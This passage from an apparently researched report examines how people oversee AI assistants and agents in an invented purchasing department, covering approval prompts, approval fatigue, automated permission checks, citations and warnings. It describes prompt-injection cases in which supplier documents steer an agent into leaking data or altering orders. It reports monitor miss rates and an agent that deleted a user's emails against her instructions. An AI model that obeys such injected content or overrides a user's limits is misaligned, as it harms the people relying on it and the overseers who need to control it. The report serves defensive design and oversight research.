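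That fits the buyers, who already know that a certificate can lapse, so the debriefing can be very short, perhaps two minutes with the answer and the register side by side. It should include those who caught the error, since someone who avoids one trap may still fall for the next. In the hospital, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a fake link after the first month and 56% after the eighth. A list of "weak" buyers based on one or two planted errors would mostly reflect bad luck.

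The choice of how often to repeat the exercise is partly guesswork. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level after four or five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. If planted errors work mainly as reminders, a few each month should do more than a large exercise once a year. The effect in the department will probably be closer to the hospital's than to the laboratory's, because the buyers, like the hospital staff, have other work to do.

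### The cost to staff trust

Deceiving staff takes time and can also harm them. In the research that Ho and colleagues review, employees who agreed to interviews mostly liked phishing simulations and said that these kept them alert, though people who resented the exercise may have been less willing to be interviewed. Other studies found stress, fatigue from too many warnings and less confidence among employees in their ability to cope.

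Planted errors could cause more resentment than a fake phishing email because they appear in work that a buyer will sign. She may start to assume that anything odd is another test and stop reporting real errors. She may also start to distrust correct answers, which the organisers could detect if they keep measuring the false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues told their participants about the deception afterwards and explained its purpose. The hospital's only debriefing was the training page, which only those who clicked saw. The invented department should debrief all its buyers, as Li and colleagues did with their participants, and should stop the test if many buyers withdraw their consent. The department depends on buyers to say when they have relied on a wrong answer, and people keep quiet when they expect to be blamed.

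## Choosing which actions a person should approve

Planted errors show how well buyers judge what an assistant tells them, but buyers who use an agent must also judge what it is about to do. In the invented department's trial with the order system, the assistant prepares an order and a buyer clicks "Approve" to send it. That approval may be the last chance to catch a false price or a wrong account number before it costs money.

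### What an approval prompt has to do

An approval prompt protects the company only if the buyer can see the action, understand its effect, know what led to it and refuse it. All four conditions can fail when outside content triggered the action.

The buyer needs to see the actual values in the action she is approving, such as the quantity, the price and the account that will receive the money. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, says that prompts asking "Allow this action?" with no context leave users essentially guessing. If the prompt says only "Place the seal order?", the buyer won't see that the account number has changed.

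She may also see every value and still not understand the effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 31 of them involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In purchasing, a prompt might read "Seals, quantity 500". If the agent took that line from a quotation in which the supplier counts in boxes of ten, approving it would order 5,000 seals.

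The reason for an action is the hardest thing to show, because it may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. After reading a supplier's note, the agent copies the full invoice lines into its report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell that anything is wrong unless she knows how the agent made the file.

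Giving people a button to refuse an action is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even when the button works, refusing can take more effort than approving. A buyer with nine renewals due on Friday can approve an order for seals in a second, but if she refuses it, she has to find another way to get them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that products distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a buyer who rejects an order from a doubtful supplier may soon get a prompt for a slightly smaller order from the same supplier.

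### Showing more in the prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from an agent working on email, documents or procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
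|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of the final sentence is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the sentence. Some of the improvement came from general caution, as people also refused more of the sound requests.

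The test overstates how well all four prompts work, because people answered only 12 requests and found something wrong with every second one, which gave them good reason to keep looking. A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's work helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on whether they reached the right answer.

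### Approval fatigue

A buyer who carefully reads her first approval prompt of the day may approve the fortieth without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this decline in attention, called approval fatigue, with the user's double role, because she wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to stop it when necessary.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing and running software. The company reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

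Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

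Because of these results, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now describes automatic checking as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says this applies on every plan. Administrators can still choose a different default for their organisation.

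### How much the figures prove

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users approve prompts carelessly. If four prompts in 2,000 were dangerous and users judged every one perfectly, they would still approve 99.8%. The 39% figure for plans is also ambiguous, because people also reject a plan when they would prefer to do the work another way. It shows that they engage with plans, which is encouraging, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

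The experiment is better evidence, although Anthropic was using it to justify a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts or how it decided when each would see the dangerous one, and those who reached 50 may have been clicking through quickly from the start. It also does not report how often testers refused safe commands.

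The automated check also misses cases, and let through 116 of the commands in the experiment. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic also acknowledged in the post that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check and Anthropic improved it, it still missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

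Two other results in the August post are weaker evidence for the check than they appear. With the check on, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

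Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

Software practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. In a survey of 107 respondents by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both sets of figures could be right, since someone can read a command carefully and still miss the danger in it, but people also report their own habits unreliably.

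Yan's experiment comes closest to an independent test, since Yan is the sole author and had no institutional funding. Its 113 participants are also more like buyers, because they all worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model selected which actions needed approval. It flagged all seven, but people still approved 46% of them.

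A third group wrote rules in advance for whether the agent could always, sometimes or never do things like spend money. This group did worst, blocking only about 40% of unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

These detection rates are far higher than Anthropic's 13.6%, but more than a third of the actions in Yan's test were unwanted, and none came after a long run of harmless prompts. Some were also hardly dangerous, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. The second group's result matters most to the purchasing department, because it shows that software can pick out exactly the right actions and still achieve little if the person reviewing them approves them anyway.

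### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

A person can also supervise an agent continuously and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on web pages built to manipulate visitors, for instance by ticking a data-sharing box in advance or adding an extra item to the basket. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

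Averaged across the 16 kinds of manipulation, people avoided 72% when working alone and 85% when supervising. Supervisors did better on ten kinds, equally well on four and worse on two. (Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but in four of those tasks everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions.) The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, from 33% to 80%. The largest loss was on a page that made registration look compulsory, from 40% to 25%, but each group had only 10 to 12 people, so this was a drop from four people to three.

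Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When Operator did the tasks without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided an average of 54% of those five, compared with 33% for people working alone, but they still fell for nearly half of the manipulations that the agent would have asked them about.

The supervisors also noticed less. When asked, they reported seeing nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said that the agent clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. They often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. A buyer who supervises this way might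 miss an order to the wrong supplier if the agent otherwise behaved as expected.

### Forbid, limit, check or ask

The company does not have to put every action to a buyer. It can forbid an action, allow it within fixed limits, have software check it or ask a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the products often offer only the last two, and that users have little control over the automatic review. An organisation that runs its own order system can add the first two itself. The invented department might divide its actions like this:

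| Action | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Forbid | One error could redirect every later payment |
| Reorder a listed item at the contract price, up to $500 | Allow within limits | The order system can compare each value with the contract |
| Move the delivery date of an existing order | Check automatically | Requests vary too much for a fixed rule, and a buyer can reverse a mistake |
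| Renew a contract, or order from a new supplier | Ask a person | The decision depends on things the software may not know |

A fixed limit works as well on the fiftieth order as on the first, whatever a supplier's document contains. However, someone has to foresee what could go wrong. Like the threshold for checks, a $500 limit fails if someone splits a larger order into smaller ones, so it also needs a limit on the weekly total.

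Automatic checking suits actions that look dangerous, like the commands in Anthropic's experiment. It is much weaker when the agent does what the buyer asked but uses a wrong value, as in the Amazon study's refund case. For a price or an account number, the department would do better to have the order system compare the value with its own records and stop the order if they differ.

The remaining actions are those where a person's judgement adds something. The buyer can ring the warehouse, or she may remember that a supplier stopped replying the last time a delivery failed. Every unnecessary prompt uses up attention she needs for these decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which reviewers tire. In the model, past a certain number of questions, asking about more actions lets more harmful ones through. This result doesn't come from an experiment on people,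 so it can't be used to set that number for a buyer.

The department should also be wary of a button marked "Always allow". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Approving 50 orders from one supplier doesn't mean a buyer has decided that the next 50 are safe.

### What fewer, larger decisions would have to achieve

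Suppose the department instead asked the buyers to approve every action. The 40 of them would answer 2,000 prompts a week, or ten each per working day, and four of the 2,000 would be dangerous. If they refused 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 0.5 a week. At the 5% rate that the testers reached after 50 prompts, they would stop 0.2, so between 3.5 and 3.8 dangerous actions would go through every week. At 16 seconds a prompt, the median time for the shortest version in Hossain and colleagues' study, the buyers would together spend about nine hours a week answering them.

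An automated check that worked as well on orders as Anthropic's did on commands would stop about 3.6 of the four. If it also blocked 0.4% of sound actions, the buyers would have about eight of these mistakes to sort out each week.

Keeping all 2,000 prompts as a backup to the check would add almost no protection. Anthropic's testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check had let through. In the department, the check would miss 0.44 dangerous actions a week. If the buyers also refused 5% of those, they would catch about one a year and spend about 470 hours clicking to do it.

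The alternative is to ask each buyer for one substantial decision a week and leave everything else to the other three options. The number of dangerous actions that buyers would then refuse is

dangerous actions among the 40 decisions × detection rate

To beat the 0.54 refusals a week that the 2,000 prompts produce at best, the buyers would need these detection rates:

| Dangerous actions among the 40 decisions | Detection rate needed |
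|---|---|
| 4 | More than 13.6% |
| 2 | More than 27% |
| 1 | More than 54% |

The limits and automatic checks would have to stop the dangerous actions that never reach a buyer. If three of the four dangerous actions each week reached a buyer and buyers caught half of them, buyers would stop 1.5 a week, nearly three times as many as before. They would have time to check, since nine hours divided among 40 decisions is almost 14 minutes each. They would also have more reason to check, because about one decision in 13 would be dangerous, compared with one prompt in 500 before.

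But if the automated check reviews the 40 decisions first, it will remove most of the obviously dangerous ones, and the rest will look fine. More time won't help a buyer who has only the information the check used, so she should spend the 14 minutes on something the agent did not supply, such as the signed contract or the certifier's register.

A larger decision also must not become one click that approves 50 steps. Even if a person approves a plan, the agent may later do things that the plan didn't include. For example, it may open a supplier's document an hour after the buyer approves the plan, and she will not have approved anything the document then leads it to do. Plan approval is still appealing because people do seem to read plans, but Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

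The department therefore asks buyers for approval once the order is ready to place. The prompt shows the supplier, quantity, total and account beside the corresponding details in the contract, with the source of each value. If any value changes after the buyer approves, the order system cancels the approval and asks again. The department can plant a few false values in these prompts, as it did in the assistant's answers, to test whether buyers catch them at the required rate. Until it knows, it should limit trial orders to amounts it could afford to lose.

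## Showing sources and warning users

The assistant's answers are harder to check than the order system's approval prompt, which puts two account numbers side by side so that a buyer can compare them in seconds. When the invented buyer asked about the seal supplier, she got four facts from four sources in one paragraph. A better display could show her which facts to doubt, and a well-placed warning could get her to check them.

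### What the buyer needs to see

To judge the sentence about the supplier's certificate, the buyer needs to know whether its source is from outside the company, who wrote that source and when, and whether it supports the sentence. Suppose the assistant writes that the supplier "holds a current quality certificate" and links to the supplier's web page, which says "certified since 2019". The link is genuine and the page is about the right certificate, but it doesn't say that the certificate is still valid.

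The usual displays each leave something out:

| Display | What it tells the buyer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of links under the answer | Which pages the assistant used | Which sentence depends on which page |
| Citation after each sentence | Which page belongs to which sentence | Who wrote the page, and whether it supports the sentence, unless she opens it |
| Separate web and internal answers | Where the assistant found each statement | Who wrote it, since a supplier's email counts as internal |
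| Grade for each source | How far to trust the author | Whether the assistant reported the source correctly |

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine assistants in July 2025 and found that all of them placed citations within the text. Seven also showed a preview when the user hovered over a citation. Claude gave exactly ten citations for every question, while DeepSeek averaged about two. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) points out that too few citations make claims hard to verify, while too many can slow readers down and make their decisions less accurate.

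For the invented department, the most useful display would put a short line giving the source under each sentence that matters. Under the certificate sentence, it might read: "Supplier's own website, undated: 'certified since 2019'". The buyer would see the gap without clicking. The software should copy the author, date and passage from the stored source, because a model could get them wrong if it wrote them. If the display also splits the answer in two, it should divide the sentences by who wrote the source, so that the sales representative's email appears with the outside content.

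### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services face a similar problem when they pass on reports from informants. Many use a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. A number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. The two ratings are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true.

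A buyer might grade the invented answer like this:

| Statement | Source | Grade | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract allows a one-year extension with 60 days' notice | Signed contract | A1 | A later amendment |
| Deliveries have been on time since June | Email from the supplier's representative | C3 | The warehouse's records |
| The supplier holds a current certificate | Supplier's website, undated | C3 | The certifier's register |
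| The competitor has stopped making this seal | Anonymous forum comment | F6 | A call to the competitor |

The supplier gets a C, "fairly reliable", because it has been honest in the past but wants the renewal. Its claim about deliveries gets a 3, "possibly true". If the warehouse's records show three late deliveries, that claim drops from C3 to C5, though one bad claim need not change the supplier's letter. The forum comment gets an F6 because there is no basis for judging its source or its truth. It may still be accurate, since the commenter may work for the competitor and know exactly what happened.

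A single score would hide these differences. The forum comment and the disproved delivery claim might both be rated "low", but the buyer should investigate the first and reject the second. The code also helps prevent false confirmation if people apply it properly. The representative's email can't raise the website's claim to a 1, because both come from the supplier.

The code has one gap when the reader is using an AI assistant. An intelligence analyst can usually read the report they are grading, but the buyer reads the assistant's paraphrase of a source. She therefore needs a third mark showing whether the assistant's sentence matches its source.

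If the model assigns the grades, it might give too high a letter to a supplier's page that presents itself as an official register. The department could instead set the letters by rule, using its inventory of who can write to each source, and leave the numbers at 6 until a person has checked the statement. Most statements would then have a 6 beside them, which is accurate but not very helpful to readers.

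### Citations that nobody opens

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. Each of the 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it. The researchers showed some participants addresses that matched the answer and showed others addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

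Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. They write in their summary that even random citations raised trust, but their detailed results support this less clearly. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers random citations that participants had checked. Those answers had an average trust score of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be chance. People who check a citation may already doubt the answer, so the comparison can't show how a random citation affects someone who doesn't check it.

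The researchers took ChatGPT's answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations, which increased trust, were to pages the model hadn't used.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 5,151 people read a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions showed sources, some showed how confident the chatbot was, and one showed neither. Both kinds of indicator slightly affected how people judged the answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct, which a buyer seldom finds out. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw, which suggests that people take some account of the stakes without being prompted.

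Few people check citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants did so for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although they only had to hover the mouse over a citation. Hovering showed only the page's address, so this figure doesn't measure whether anyone read the page.

The best figures on everyday behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of the 68,879 different Google searches in the records, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

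The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, some of which may need only a short answer. Pew Research Center also had to run the searches again in April to see what Google displayed, so some of the summaries may have changed in between. But correcting for these problems could not raise the 1% by much. Many of these people presumably wanted to know something trivial, and a buyer with a contract to renew has more reason to click.

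People may not check sources even when they have a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 students a single task, judging the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants, and didn't mention the references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is too small to show which assistant displays references best.

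People describe themselves as more careful than the low click rates suggest. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, and most said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. Both findings could be true if people check, for example, one answer in ten and remember doing it.

### What they would find if they did

AI assistants now rarely invent citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a study from September 2026, found that assistants made up only 1–2% of their citations. More often, they cite a real page that doesn't support the sentence or was a poor choice of source.

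In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both faults. They took 11,200 questions from online forums, in fields such as medicine, law and finance where expertise matters and companies have something to sell, and put them to ten models with web search. They then collected the cited pages and had another model judge 761,495 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a source it cited. In 30.6% of the pairs the sentence misrepresented its source, and in 27.1% the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Their figures imply that just under half of the citations had neither fault.

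Choosing unsuitable sources and misrepresenting sources were largely independent faults, and models that did well on one often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. A buyer therefore can't assume that an assistant has represented a source correctly just because the source is respectable. Companies' own pages made up about 21% of citations for every model, so purchasing answers would probably often include suppliers' claims about themselves too.

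These rates depend on the judging model, whose ratings agreed well with those of human judges on 200 samples for each measure. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and many of the rest were forums. They also rated suitability by type of page, so their method would fail a carefully written blog and pass a carelessly written official page. Newer models have replaced several of those they tested.

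Journalists found similar problems in AI assistants' answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major errors of accuracy in 20%, as reported in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

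An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of answers, so there was some improvement within eight months. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. News also changes faster than most facts about seals, so the percentages may not apply to purchasing.

In everyday use, citations probably reassure people more often than they help them check an answer. They raise trust among people who never open them, and many don't support the sentence they follow. But Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, although they still sometimes relied on it too much.

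Opening a source won't expose a lie that a supplier has put on its own website. Suppose the 40 buyers open the sources for one answer in ten and spot half of the harmful claims they check. With one harmful claim a day, they would catch about one every 20 working days. Showing the author, date and passage without a click should work better, because most people never click. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence in a drop-down panel than with links to other sites.

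### General warnings about error

Many assistants display a notice that AI can make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues complain that products tell people to "double-check" but give them almost no way to do it. A notice might still make people more careful.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which tested whether they had picked up its bias. The table gives their error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

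| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
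| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments support warnings. In the first, people who read about the error rate made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, at least in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. They did no worse on the samples that the AI got right, so the warning did not simply make them reject its advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress errors than accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

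The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never used the AI. The warning had no significant effect while the AI was on, and the assisted groups made about eight times as many errors as the people working alone. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit from the warning after the AI was switched off, because the warned group's error rate then did not differ significantly from that of the people who had never used it, while the unwarned group's did. But the two assisted groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the warning may have helped a little, but this experiment doesn't establish that it did.

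The participants' estimates suggest why a general warning does so little. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22.3% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true figure of 16.7% than either of the other groups' guesses, yet they followed its bad advice most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. Participants knew roughly how often the AI failed, but they couldn't tell from that whether to reject a particular suggestion.

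### Making people think first

An interface can also make people think before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

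People liked the most effective designs least. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This is unfortunate because Ibrahim and colleagues report that people who enjoy such thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI.

Deciding first should help because of anchoring. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. But people can also anchor on their own first opinion. In a later study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether or not the AI was right.

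The invented department could use this for its 40 larger decisions each week. Before the assistant answers, the buyer would write down whether she wants to renew and what she knows about the supplier's deliveries. If that takes two minutes, it adds up to 80 minutes a week. Doing the same for all 1,000 daily answers would take 33 hours a day, and the buyers would soon type anything to get past this step. It also helps only where the buyer already knows something relevant. She can say whether recent deliveries were late, but she may not know what the competitor is making.

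### Specific warnings and what they cost

A warning is more useful if it concerns one claim, appears while the buyer can still act on it and leads to a quick check. In the invented department, it might read: "The only source for this certificate is the supplier. Open the certifier's register." It would appear beside the sentence about the certificate, with a link to the right entry.

To show this, the software has to identify a claim about a certificate and check that only the supplier's documents support it, which it can do if it has recorded who wrote each source. It doesn't have to establish that the certificate is out of date. This is much easier than detecting lies, though the software will miss some claims and sometimes link to the wrong entry. Li and colleagues' study offers some experimental support for emphasising quick checks, since its alert helped most in the tasks where checking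 was easy.

A confidence percentage is a poor way to tell users how far to trust an answer. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young users about confidence labels, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

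If every answer carries a warning, each buyer sees 25 a day, nearly all of them on sound answers, and learns to ignore them, much as people stop reading approval prompts. Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments took about 14 minutes and showed the warning once, at the start, so a manager can't infer from them what effect it would have after six months.

The assistant could warn only about answers that repeat a claim from an outsider with something to gain. Suppose, as before, that these make up one answer in ten and contain nine-tenths of the harmful claims. Buyers would then see 100 warnings a day in total, or two or three each, and about one warning in 111 would concern a harmful claim. That is nine times the rate for a notice on every answer, but most checks would still turn up no harmful claim, so each check has to take very little effort.

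If the link to the register shortens a check from three minutes to 20 seconds, the buyer's time costs about $0.22 instead of $2. Assuming the check finds half of the harmful claims, it pays for itself when more than about $50 is at stake, down from $440. All 100 checks would cost the department about $22 a day. The department could reduce the number of checks further by skipping orders too small to matter.

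Buyers may also assume that someone has checked any answer without a warning. They could then accept the forum comment about the competitor if the rule covers only suppliers' claims about themselves. The department should plant errors in some answers that carry no warning and see whether buyers catch fewer of them than before the warnings began. It should also record how often buyers follow each link. If nearly everyone dismisses a warning after a month, the department should make its check easier or remove the warning, because buyers who get used to dismissing one warning may dismiss others.

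## Setting rules and keeping them in force

The invented department's warnings and other measures will probably lapse unless somebody is responsible for them. The department therefore needs to decide in advance who may connect the assistant to a new source and who may switch it off while orders are waiting.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests sorting tasks by risk. It treats drafting generic text and summarising harmless public material as safer uses, and decisions, legal matters and anything with sensitive data as riskier ones. This doesn't help a purchasing department much, because nearly everything a buyer does involves a decision or a confidential price. The invented department's rule lists particular tasks and claims instead.

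### A rule on one page

This is the department's first version:

> **Using the purchasing assistant.** The head of purchasing and the IT security manager must both approve, in writing, anything new that the assistant can read, send or change. Their approval lapses after six months. Do not use web search to compare open bids, check bank details or confirm a safety certificate. Before you put a claim about a certificate, a delivery record or another company into a file, check it against a second source that the supplier did not write, and note the source, the date and your initials. Any duty manager may pause the assistant for one working day without asking anyone. The head of purchasing and the IT security manager decide together when to restart it. If you find a bad answer, send it to the assistant's reporting address, even if you have already acted on it. We will reply within two working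 days and will not use your report in your appraisal. The head of purchasing may allow an exception for one order, in writing, for up to five working days. The deputy head of purchasing is responsible for these rules and publishes the monthly number of exceptions and reports.

The rules make it easier to pause the assistant than to restart it because a needless pause costs little, while one payment to a thief's account could cost far more. If each of the department's 1,000 daily answers saves a buyer two minutes, a day without the assistant adds about 33 hours of work, or $1,300 at $40 an hour.

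The promise about appraisals covers honest mistakes, including careless ones, but not hiding them. A buyer who expects trouble for reporting an error may keep quiet, as staff at West Midlands Police did at first about Copilot.

### Trying the rule on a deadline and an old report

In the invented example, the seal contract runs out in ten weeks and extending it requires 60 days' notice, so the buyer has ten days to act. Suppose she starts on the last afternoon and the certifier's register is offline until Monday. Under the rule, she can leave the certificate out of the file and lose the current price, or ask the head of purchasing for an exception. If the head is on a plane, she will probably type in the supplier's claim and add her initials.

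The department changes its rules so that the deputy can grant exceptions when the head is away and a buyer can record a claim she has marked "supplier's claim, not checked". If she does, nobody may order seals under the extended contract until she has looked at the register. This works only if the extension doesn't commit the company to buying anything. Otherwise, someone senior has to choose between a possibly lapsed certificate and a higher price.

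For nine renewals with three claims each, the rule requires 27 checks, which take 81 minutes at three minutes each. A buyer can find that time over a week but not on a Friday afternoon, so the department reminds her ten working days before each notice date.

The second test is a false claim that is already in the company's records. In March, a colleague copied the assistant's statement about the certificate into the annual supplier review. The statement came from the supplier's website, and the certificate had lapsed. In September, the assistant quotes the review. The buyer follows the rule by accepting the review as her second source, since the supplier didn't write it, but she is still relying on the supplier's word.

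The department therefore adds a sentence: "An internal document counts only if it names a source that would count on its own." Most old reports name no source, so the buyers have to recheck the claims in them. If the review covers 120 suppliers, checking every certificate takes about six hours.

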